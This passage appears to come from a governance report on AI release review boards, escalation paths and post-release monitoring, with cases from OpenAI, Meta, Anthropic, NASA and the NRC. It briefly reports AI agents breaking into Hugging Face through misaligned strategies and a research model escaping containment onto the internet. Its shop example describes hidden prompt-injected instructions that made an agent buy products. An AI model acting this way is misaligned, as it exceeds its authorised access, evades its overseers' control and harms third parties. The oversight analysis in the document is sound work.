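Paragraph 11, the most specific, lets the committee require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee could therefore stop a model that OpenAI's framework would let through, such as one that flatters unstable users but has no dangerous skill in biology or hacking. OpenAI made a matching commitment in Delaware, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

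The memorandum names nobody who can override a halt, so on paper the committee has a veto without override. The nonprofit's board of directors could still narrow the committee's authority. It would have to give the California attorney general advance notice of any material change but would not need permission, and paragraph 11 sets no minimum notice period. Some other changes, such as a new mission for the company, require at least 21 days' notice. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

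#### How the committee has used its power

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 about the committee's record. In their courtroom report for The Verge, Lopatto and Field (2026) quote him as saying that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". According to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, its requests for more data before a final review had also delayed models on many other occasions. Kolter added that the committee had met no pushback.

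This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. It is weaker evidence that its decisions bind, because nobody resisted them. Kolter did not describe a case of the committee refusing a release that the chief executive wanted and the refusal holding. "Requested" is also milder than "ordered", though a request may be enough when it comes from a body that can halt a release. The names of the two models and the reasons for the delays are not public. His count does not include the September decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which CBS News covered in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

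The larger uncertainty is the scope of the approval right. OpenAI has not published the contract, the nonprofit's 2024 resolution on the committee's authority, or its interpretation of "safety and security". The memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but only part of that practice is public. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases.

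That leaves the committee's role in many decisions unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server during cyber tests. The company patched the server and resumed the tests three days later, shortly before agents broke into Hugging Face. Resuming the tests was plainly a security decision, but outsiders cannot tell whether it needed the committee's approval or whether the committee knew about it. Not For Private Gain also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The group presumes that OpenAI is keeping its promise of an approval right, but could not confirm that the right remains in place.

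OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* predates the restructuring. It gives the committee "visibility into processes" and a right to review decisions, and lets the board of directors reverse them. An employee who relied on it would not learn that the committee itself can halt a release. When a company moves the power to stop a release, it should update its internal procedures at the same time, or staff may take an urgent concern to the wrong people.

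### Meta's Oversight Board

Some decisions of Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body, are binding on the company, and others are advisory. In 2019, Meta, then called Facebook, created an irrevocable trust with an initial $130 million. The trust owns a separate company that employs the Board's staff and contracts with its members. Meta cannot take the money back or dismiss a member whose ruling it dislikes.

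Meta has promised to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts within seven days unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta may reject these recommendations but must respond to them publicly within 60 days, an arrangement known as "comply or explain".

The Oversight Board used both its binding and advisory powers in a 2023 case. Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had threatened his opponents with violence in a video, which Meta left up as newsworthy. The Board issued a binding order to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts, which would have taken a head of government off the platform.

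Meta has generally carried out the Oversight Board's binding rulings. By the board's own count in late 2025, Meta had also acted on about three quarters of more than 300 nonbinding recommendations. That is a high rate for advice, but the count includes recommendations that Meta followed only in part, and it gives minor and major changes equal weight.

Meta can also make large changes without asking the Oversight Board. In January 2025, it announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The Board's power to rule on posts gave it no say in the decision, and it later criticised Meta for acting hastily.

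An AI company could copy the trust and the duty to reply fairly easily, but the binding rulings would be harder because blocking one model could cost its developer billions of dollars, while one post is worth almost nothing to Meta.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic lets outsiders elect some of its directors but gives them no power over what it releases. These outsiders are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares, Class T, that carries the right to elect directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's outside lawyers explained the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The number of directors the trustees elect was to grow as the company passed milestones in age and funding, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*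 mentions.

If the trustees thought a coming model was too dangerous, they could block it only by persuading their own directors, who have four of the seven seats, to overrule the chief executive, or by replacing them with others who would. That might work for a dispute that lasts months, but probably not for a launch next week.

A vacancy and a tie-breaking rule can together weaken a trust's majority on a company's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), describes Anthropic's board in October 2026, shortly before the company sold shares to the public. One of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three trust directors and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the two groups had voted opposite ways, Amodei could have broken the tie. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, describes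 the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members. Authorised seats can be empty, so the trustees need to fill vacancies quickly to keep a majority of the directors who actually vote.

The prospectus also gives the founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker stresses that the structure is hard to change because several groups must agree. Both can be right, because the founders and employees are among those groups. Outsiders cannot fully check how secure the trust is because its governing agreement is not public.

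The trustees' power to approve Risk Reports that rely on a comparison with competitors is more direct, but it is not tied to any particular launch. Stokel-Walker could not tell from the prospectus who has the final say over releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

| Body | What it can decide | Basis of its power | Who can undo its decision or its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends only | Company policy | The chief executive or a designated alternate |
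| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release or require safeguards | Nonprofit's resolution, contract, agreement with a regulator | The nonprofit's board of directors, after notice to California |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Whether a post stays up | Meta's published commitments, supported by a trust | Nobody for a single ruling, unless the law forbids compliance |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills four of seven directors' seats, and whether to approve some Risk Reports | Special shares and company policy | The founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading |

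OpenAI's committee has the most direct power over AI releases of the four, but the public knows least about its limits.

### Objections to binding power

Directors owe duties to the company and cannot let somebody else perform them, so company lawyers may object to giving a review board a veto. They are right if the veto is permanent and held by employees or by outsiders with no legal tie to the company. If the directors can override the veto, they keep the last word and are using their authority through a procedure they chose, as they do when they require two signatures on a large payment. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law also protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, committees or suitably chosen experts, so they can usually follow a review board's advice without fear of liability. The directors' duties are a reason to give the power of override to the board of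 directors rather than to the product manager.

Managers are more likely to worry about speed, because a competitor may release first or a customer may not wait. The total delay depends on how many releases the review board can stop and for how long. If the board objects to four launches at the company with 400 a year and holds each for 15 working days, it adds 60 days of delay, or an average of 0.15 days per launch. Three weeks could still be expensive for the four products concerned, and a charter should never let the board delay an urgent security fix. About 20 months after OpenAI's committee gained the power to request delays, it had formally done so only twice. That gives little support to the fear of constant obstruction, though it could also mean that the committee defers too readily.

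The hardest objection to answer is that companies will refuse to give a board binding authority. None of OpenAI, Meta or Axon voluntarily gave a board a veto over a valuable product. OpenAI made its promises when it needed two attorneys general not to oppose a restructuring. Meta accepted binding rulings on posts, where each decision has little effect on its business. Axon kept its review board advisory and then ignored one of its votes.

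People who want a review board to have binding powers should press for them when the company needs something, such as a licence, an investment or a large public contract. A company that rejects a veto may still accept a short hold and a duty to give reasons, since neither prevents it from eventually releasing a product. Together, they would have required Axon to answer its ethics board's 8 to 4 vote before going further. A company that refuses even these has at least made clear that its review board is advisory, and employees and customers can judge it on that basis.

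### A specimen authority clause

This clause gives the review board a veto over Tier 3 systems, but the veto can be overridden. It assumes a seven-member board and a Delaware company. The company's lawyers would need to make it consistent with the certificate of incorporation.

> The board of directors adopts this charter. Only the directors, acting as a board, may amend it or dissolve the review board, after giving the review board 30 days' written notice with reasons. No amendment applies to a system already under review. Developers must not release a Tier 3 system until at least four members of the review board have voted to approve it. Absences, abstentions and vacancies do not count as approval. Five members form a quorum. The review board must decide within 15 working days of receiving a complete evidence file. If it misses this deadline, the release remains on hold and the case passes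 to the committee of directors named in Schedule C, which must decide within five working days under the same acceptance standard. The review board may attach conditions to an approval. Developers must meet each condition before release unless the review board sets a later date, and the review board's staff must confirm that they have met it. If developers miss a later date, the approval ends. In a Tier 2 case, a delegated reviewer's refusal holds the release until the developers satisfy the reviewer or the review board decides otherwise. Only the committee named in Schedule C may override the review board. It must do so by a recorded vote, without the participation of the chief executive or any director responsible for the product, and must answer each of the review board's objections in writing. Developers must then wait five working days before release. Developers may release a fix without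 prior approval if it only reduces an existing risk, but must notify the review board within one working day. Any release date an employee promises a customer must be subject to any approval this charter requires. The company must publish this clause and any amendment to it.

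## Escalation when the review board and the developers disagree

Even if a charter lets a committee of directors override the review board, developers may not know how to reach that committee, what to send it, or whether the product can go on sale in the meantime. An escalation path settles these questions before a dispute arises, when nobody yet knows which side the answers will favour.

### The steps of an escalation path

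Either side should be able to escalate a disagreement. Developers will usually do so because the review board has refused approval. The board may need to if developers fail to meet a condition, release a system without approval, or maintain that a system needs no review, as in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

Disagreement is harder to handle when a single board member dissents. Suppose five of the seven members approve the hiring software, but a sixth thinks the tests on older applicants were faulty. That member may be the only one who read the tests closely. But if one member could stop a release indefinitely, each would hold a veto that the charter gave only to the board as a whole. The charter could let a single member refer an approval to the directors and delay the release for up to five working days, unless the directors extend the delay.

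The two sides then write a joint statement of what they disagree about. This works better than two separate briefs because they have to work out which facts they agree on. For example, both may accept that there is a three-point gap in rejection rates and disagree only about whether recruiters will correct it. The reviewers' original evaluation should be escalated with the statement, unedited. Managers who think the evaluation is wrong can attach comments.

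Each level needs its own deadline. If the charter sets only an overall limit of 20 working days, the first level can use 19 of them and leave the directors one day to decide.

Whoever settles the dispute should outrank both sides and have no stake in the release date. A chief executive outranks both but has often promised the launch to investors or customers, so the specimen authority clause leaves overrides to a committee of directors that excludes the chief executive.

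The charter must also specify whether that committee judges the facts or only checks that everyone followed the procedure. At the US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre, staff can appeal above the centre's director only on procedural grounds, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of dissent procedures at six federal agencies. A procedural check is quick and requires less expertise, but it lets a wrong decision stand if the procedure was followed. For a system that could cause severe harm, the directors should judge the facts, using the same evidence file and acceptance standard as the review board. The review board should see any new evidence developers offer at this stage before the directors do, so that developers can't save their best evidence for a more sympathetic audience.

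The directors should give their reasons to both sides and to the reviewers whose evaluation started the dispute. A short summary without security details would show other employees whether objections get a serious answer.

### The rule for the meantime

The most important rule in the path is whether the release may go ahead during the dispute, because it determines who gains from delay.

Suppose the hiring software will earn $20,000 a working day, and the review board wants a change that would cost $1 million. If the developers may release the software during the dispute, they will earn $1.2 million over 60 working days, even if they lose. This gives them a strong reason to answer questions slowly. Applicants whom the software wrongly rejects in those 60 days will probably never get the jobs.

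A hold gives the review board the advantage. Suppose a 60-day hold costs the developers $1.2 million, or $20,000 a day. If they think they have a 60% chance of winning, and contesting the change is worth $600,000 to them on average before the cost of delay, they will give in whenever they expect the dispute to last more than 30 days. The board could therefore get even a pointless change accepted by being slow.

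A deadline reduces both advantages. If a dispute can last only 10 working days, developers gain at most $200,000 by stalling when they can release in the meantime, and lose at most $200,000 when the release is on hold. The limit on their losses makes it worthwhile to contest a change they expect to defeat.

If the deadline passes without a decision, the case should move to the next level automatically, as overdue Tier 3 reviews do under the specimen authority clause, so that neither side wins by default. One side might still stall because it expects a more favorable response at the next level, so the register should record who missed the deadline.

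Even with short deadlines, a charter has to choose between holding and releasing a disputed system, and holding is the better rule for the higher tiers. The company can count the sales it loses in ten days and may recover some of them, whereas harm to outsiders can be permanent. If the dispute concerns an update, the earlier version can stay in use.

### NASA's formal dissent

NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the wing. Engineers who worried about the impact wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not try to get the pictures.

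The accident investigators recommended an independent engineering authority with "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost" (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*). NASA now has three such Technical Authorities, for engineering, safety, and health. Under its governance handbook (NASA, 2023), the agency appoints and funds them separately from the projects they oversee. A project manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs their formal agreement. If the risk is to human life, the people who would face it, or their official spokesperson, must also agree. No AI company could ask every job applicant for consent, but a review board could include someone who speaks for applicants.

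The handbook also sets out a procedure called Formal Dissent, which anyone at NASA can use against a decision:

1. The dissenter asks NASA to record the disagreement and resolve it formally. A mere preference doesn't qualify. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* gives the example "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it."
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions, their reasons and what they recommend.
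3. They present this together to the next level of management. If the dispute is between a project and a Technical Authority, it rises one level in both chains of command, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*.
4. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal level by level, up to the Administrator, who heads the agency.
5. Anyone who rejects the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

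The Project On Government Oversight found that NASA usually puts the disputed decision on hold, but a manager may proceed by accepting responsibility for the risk. The procedure has no time limits. Two cases that a NASA safety manager helped with took between four and seven months, partly because the people involved worked at different sites. At least two dissents have reached the Administrator. NASA keeps no central record, so nobody knows how many employees have filed dissents or how often they won.

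A public disagreement at NASA shows how an override can work. In June 2006, two of about 20 senior officials voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, Kestenbaum (2006) reported for NPR. The two, chief engineer Chris Scolese and head of safety Bryan O'Connor, feared that foam would again damage the shuttle. Administrator Mike Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the International Space Station. "I do not see this as being a crew loss situation," he said in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*.

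The two objectors wrote their dissent by hand on the official certificate of flight readiness, according to *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006). They added that they did not oppose Griffin's decision, because the crew had a refuge. Anyone could later find out who had accepted the risk and over whose objection. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely, although one safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right about the risk.

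Griffin had also attended the review. O'Connor told Spaceflight Now that he did not appeal because the Administrator "was the appeal level" and had already heard the argument. A company has the same problem if its chief executive sits in on the review board's meetings and then rules on appeals against its decisions.

The Formal Dissent process works only if someone files a dissent. Hyde and colleagues at NASA's Goddard centre describe a problem they call "churn". In its most common form, managers have accepted a risk but engineers still strongly disagree, and the argument drags on because nobody has filed a dissent to force a resolution.

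NASA's problems with dissent may also have outlasted the reforms. In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule had serious technical trouble on its first flight with astronauts. NASA did not classify this as a major mishap until February 2026. Its new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed the delay on internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule, according to ClickOrlando (2026). Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, sees many of the same obstacles to dissent that he and his colleagues found when they studied the Columbia accident.

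### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission created its differing professional opinion procedure in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. An employee or contractor can use it to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. Since 2006, a separate non-concurrence procedure has covered objections to decisions still in draft.

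Under the procedure in NRC (2023), the objector files a form that describes the agency's position, the objection, the likely consequences if the agency doesn't change its position, and the alternatives. An official screens the filing and may try to settle the matter informally. If that fails, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list the objector supplies. The panel and the objector agree on a summary of the issues, and the panel then investigates and writes a report. A senior manager makes the decision and does not have to follow the panel. An employee, but not a contractor, can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

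| Stage | Time goal in 2023, in working days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt at an informal solution | 10 |
| Appointing the panel | 10 |
| Panel's report | 75 |
| Manager's decision | 30 |
| Filing an appeal | 15 |
| Decision on the appeal | 77 |

The whole route adds up to 227 working days, or more than ten months, and the agency often missed its time targets. The Project On Government Oversight found that most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days to decide, when the target was 120.

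A slow dissent procedure is of little use against a decision with immediate effects. At the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence let the reactor run for 10 days without it. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that the owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and that the NRC agreed. Staff filed differing opinions against the approval. Even a review that met the later goal of 135 working days, or about six months, would have ended long after the 62 days.

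In March 2026 the NRC cut its target times to 11 to 21 working days for a differing professional opinion and 11 to 15 for a non-concurrence, which had typically taken 59. Two trial non-concurrences averaged 7.5 days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency now frees staff handling a case from other work, refuses to reopen questions it has already answered, and ranks each objection by its importance to safety. Mike King, its executive director for operations, said that many past disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that reviews would stay as thorough.

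Two trials are not enough to confirm that. The ranking also depends on recognising at the outset which objections are serious, and NASA's managers in 2003 saw foam strikes as mainly a maintenance problem. But the trials suggest that a company could set a limit of two or three weeks, provided the people handling the dispute can put other work aside.

Staff rarely use either procedure; King puts the total at about ten times a year or less. This could mean that they settle most disagreements informally or that they are afraid to file. A 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions gives some evidence of fear, since every respondent reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings or lost career opportunities. The group was small and the survey recorded perceptions, not proven retaliation, but such accounts are likely to make colleagues hesitate to file.

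Filing an objection can also succeed. In 2019, the NRC clarified its policies on reactor fuel after an employee appealed the rejection of his objection. The executive director praised his "critical thinking" and told him several important changes would follow.

### Google's Bard

Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two news reports, based mostly on unnamed current and former employees and internal documents, describe how Google handled its reviewers' objections.

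The pressure to release Google's AI began well before the review. In December 2022, the company's leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessments of potential harm. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a council of research and safety executives that the chief executive was pushing hard to release the company's AI. In a recording quoted in The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation group, relayed his message to her staff: "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

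Gennai also told her group that compromises might be necessary. Products had to score 100% on child safety, but on fairness, she said, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). One employee who tried Bard before the launch reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message in which an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

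In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release of Bard. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources described her as overruling the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an experiment.

Gennai disputes that she weakened the document. She told The New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that she had escalated her expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch". Google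 said that it had limited the launch because of the debates, and that responsible AI remained a top priority.

By Gennai's account, Google had an escalation path and used it, but even she does not say that the leaders saw the recommendation to block the launch. They might have launched anyway, given what Walker had told the council. But if they had received the reviewers' original document with Gennai's comments attached, they would at least have known they were rejecting the recommendation, and nobody would need to rely on anonymous sources to learn what the document contained.

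The label "experiment" removed the reviewers' right to recommend a decision here, as "not a launch" did for Axon. Neither report names the leaders who decided. Bloomberg's sources said that most ethics reviews at Google were voluntary at the time, so the reviewers could not count on a hold while they argued. Ethics staff told Bloomberg that speaking up had come to seem futile by then.

### When the path fails

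An employee may have good reason not to use the escalation path, for instance if the person who would hear the complaint also altered the evaluation. The company then needs a separate reporting channel.

Anonymity makes reporting safer but disputes harder to resolve. Since 1987, NASA employees have been able to send safety concerns to a contractor, who removes identifying details before NASA sees them. They had done so at least 808 times by July 2020. This works well for problems any inspector can check, such as a loose bolt, but in a technical argument the person deciding usually needs to question the objector. As a compromise, the NRC lets a manager file the objection and relay questions to an employee who wants to stay anonymous. Neither method would do much to hide an objector's identity on a seven-member review board, where everyone knows who objected.

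In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with protection from retaliation. Reports about that officer's own conduct can go to the board of directors. The promise covers noncompliance, so employees could report a required test they believe the company skipped, but they would need another route to challenge a decision they consider dangerous even though it followed the policy.

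California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks at companies that develop the most powerful models. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief their directors every quarter.

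Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. So a reviewer who objects to biased hiring software would have to rely on other laws, such as California's general protection for employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 also protects employees, so outside review board members would probably not qualify. A company can fill both gaps by promising in the charter to protect anyone who raises a concern in good faith.

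The last resort is to resign. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Digital Market Reports (2026) wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

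An escalation path for releases would probably not have satisfied either man, since both objected to how a company behaves in general. Resignation can make such an objection public, as it did when nine members left Axon's board, but it also removes a critic from the company's next decision. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies, which he thinks is worth the loss of internal critics. If many of them follow his advice, fewer people inside will be willing to recommend blocking a release.

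### A dispute, day by day

Suppose an online shop wants to release a customer-service agent that can make purchases with a customer's saved card. The agent made a purchase the customer had not agreed to in 6 of 2,000 test conversations (0.3%). The shop expects 50,000 conversations a day, so this rate would mean about 150 unauthorised purchases daily. Testers also hid instructions in product descriptions and got the agent to buy the product in 9 of 300 attempts. Because the harm could be widespread, staff put the agent in Tier 3.

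| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only two of the review board's seven members vote to approve. The board writes that it would accept a version in which customers confirm every purchase on a separate screen and the agent can spend at most $50 at a time. |
| 1 | The head of product enters a dispute in the register. The release stays on hold. |
| 4 | Both sides finish a joint statement. They agree on the test results and the expected number of conversations. They disagree on whether automatic refunds make 150 unauthorised purchases a day acceptable. |
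| 5 | The head of product offers a confirmation screen for purchases over $100. The board's chair declines, because five of the six unauthorised purchases cost less than that. |
| 6 | Time runs out, and staff send the case to a committee of three directors. |
| 8 | The directors hear both sides together and ask for a test of the agent with a confirmation screen for every purchase. |
| 10 | The new version makes no unauthorised purchases in 2,000 conversations and resists all 300 attacks. |
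| 11 | The directors must decide. |

The dispute could end in a modified release. The directors decline to override, and the developers accept the confirmation screen and the $50 limit. By the 3/*n* rule, the error rate could still be as high as 0.15% after 2,000 clean conversations, or 75 unauthorised purchases a day at full scale. The review board therefore approves the new version on day 12 for only 2% of customers, who have about 1,000 conversations a day. At that error rate, they would face at most 1.5 unauthorised purchases a day, costing no more than $75. The agent goes live on day 13.

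The directors could instead vote 2 to 1 to override and allow the original version. Their chair must then acknowledge in a signed document that about 150 customers a day may pay for things they did not order, and explain why refunds are an adequate answer and what the company will do about hidden instructions. If the chair's only answer to the second objection is that attacks will be rare, any reader will see that the objection has not been met. The developers must still wait five working days after the signature, so the agent goes live on day 16.

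The modified version reaches customers three days sooner, which gives the developers a reason to settle. They would have saved even more time by accepting the board's offer on day 0, but the dispute produced useful test results that neither side had when the board first voted.

Directors may sign an override without much thought, especially if they have signed many before. Requiring a signature cannot prevent that, but it lets a later investigator see what they knew.

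### A specimen escalation clause

This clause works with the specimen authority clause. Schedule D would name someone outside management, such as an ombudsman or an outside law firm, to receive confidential reports.

> The developers or the review board may start an escalation by entering it in the register within two working days of learning of the decision or conduct they dispute. A member who votes against an approval may also start one by announcing it at the same meeting. The review board decides disputes over a Tier 2 refusal or a system's tier within five working days. All other disputes follow the steps below. The release stays on hold until the escalation ends. If a single member started the escalation, it goes directly to the committee named in Schedule C, and the hold ends after five working days unless the committee extends it. Within three working days of the entry, both sides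 must write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, the points in dispute and the outcome each side wants. If one side does not contribute, the other's statement goes forward alone. Every reviewer's original evaluation must accompany the statement. Nobody may edit an evaluation, but anyone involved may attach comments. Within five working days of the entry, the chair of the review board and the head of product must meet to seek a modified release, which still needs the review board's approval. If they do not agree in time, the review board's staff must send the case to the committee without waiting for a request, and must record who missed any deadline. The committee must hear both sides together, judge the facts for itself under the standard in Schedule B, and decide within five working days of receiving the case. It may rely on new evidence only if both sides have had at least one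 working day to answer it. If the committee misses its deadline, a hold on an unapproved system continues, and the committee's chair must explain the delay in writing to the full board of directors. An override takes effect only when the committee's chair signs it by name. The signed document must identify the version to be released, the risk the committee accepts, in numbers where possible, and the people it may harm. It must also include the committee's recorded vote and its answers to the review board's objections, and set an expiry date no more than 90 days away. Within one working day, staff must send the decision and its reasons to both sides, to every reviewer whose evaluation the committee received, and to the full board of directors. Staff must give all employees a summary within ten working days. The company must not penalise anyone, including an outside member of the review board,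 for raising a concern or supporting an escalation in good faith. Anyone may report a breach of this clause confidentially or anonymously to the person named in Schedule D, who must update the reporter every month and may take the report directly to the board of directors. No agreement with the company may prevent anyone from reporting a danger or a breach of the law to a public authority.

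## Monitoring and suspension after approval

The online shop's purchasing agent went live for 2% of customers after making no unauthorised purchases in 2,000 test conversations. Real customers may talk to it differently from testers, and attackers will keep trying new tricks. The review board needs to learn quickly if the agent does worse than expected, and the shop should know in advance who will switch it off.

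### Conditions on an approval

The approval can set conditions that cover all of this. For the shop's agent, they might be as follows.

| Condition | What the review board requires |
|---|---|
| Measure | Unauthorised purchases in a random sample of 10,000 conversations a month |
| Alarm levels | Investigation at 16 purchases, suspension at 22 |
| Owner | The head of payments, with a named deputy |
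| Reporting date | The fifth working day of each month |
| Expiry date | Six months after release |
| Withdrawal | A switch that cuts the agent off from saved cards, rehearsed every quarter |

The board should set the alarm levels before release, because once the agent is earning money, its developers will be tempted to dismiss a month with 22 unauthorised purchases as unusual. One person should be responsible for monitoring, so that everyone knows whom to ask when a report doesn't arrive. That person should not be the manager whose bonus depends on the agent's sales.

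An approval lasts until somebody objects unless it has an expiry date, which makes the developers return with fresh evidence. A slow review could accidentally cut off a useful product, so the charter can extend the old approval for a few weeks if the developers applied for renewal on time.

Companies often neglect to rehearse withdrawing approval. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got onto the internet from a restricted training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, as Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it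 if the system itself goes down. That is a great improvement, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to notice a problem and decide to intervene.

### Events that force a re-review

The specimen scope clause already sends a system back to the review board when developers change it. The board should also look again when people learn something new about an unchanged system. A charter can list the events:

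- A measure reaches its alarm level, or a monitoring report is more than five working days late.
- The system seriously harms someone, or nearly does.
- A safeguard that the board relied on fails.
- New evidence contradicts the evidence file, such as an outside researcher's test or a correction by the developers.
- A similar system fails elsewhere in a way that this one might.
- The approval is about to expire.

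Late reports belong on the list because a team with bad figures has a reason to delay them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a re-review of this kind for a model built for long tasks. Limited use by OpenAI's own staff exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring. It then restored limited access.

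A charter should define the events that trigger re-review by what happened, not by the cause, which may take weeks to establish. OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. When its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company at first understood this mainly as a security issue, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. If a charter had required re-review only after a "misalignment incident", the review board would have had to wait for that conclusion.

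### Legal duties to monitor and report

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires a company that sells a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Under Article 73, the company must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a company could have to report hiring software that systematically rejects older applicants.

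| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, when the postponed high-risk rules begin |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | Legal duty since August 2025; the European Commission has had power to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
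| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The Code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay whether or not they sign it. Signatories also promise to provide an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

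These deadlines run in calendar days or hours, and generally start when the company learns of the incident. If an engineer learns on a Friday evening that a system has disrupted a power grid, a two-day limit expires on Sunday. A charter that allows two working days for an internal report would therefore put the company in breach. The charter should instead have staff alert the company's lawyers within hours. The EU rules accept an incomplete first report, so the company can send one before it finishes investigating.

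Article 73 also requires the company to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Engineers can still switch the system off, but they should save an exact copy and the logs before they fix anything.

The two state laws cover only developers of the most powerful models and a narrow set of events. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A review board that waited for a legally reportable incident would therefore miss most of what it should re-examine.

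### The stopping rule in clinical trials

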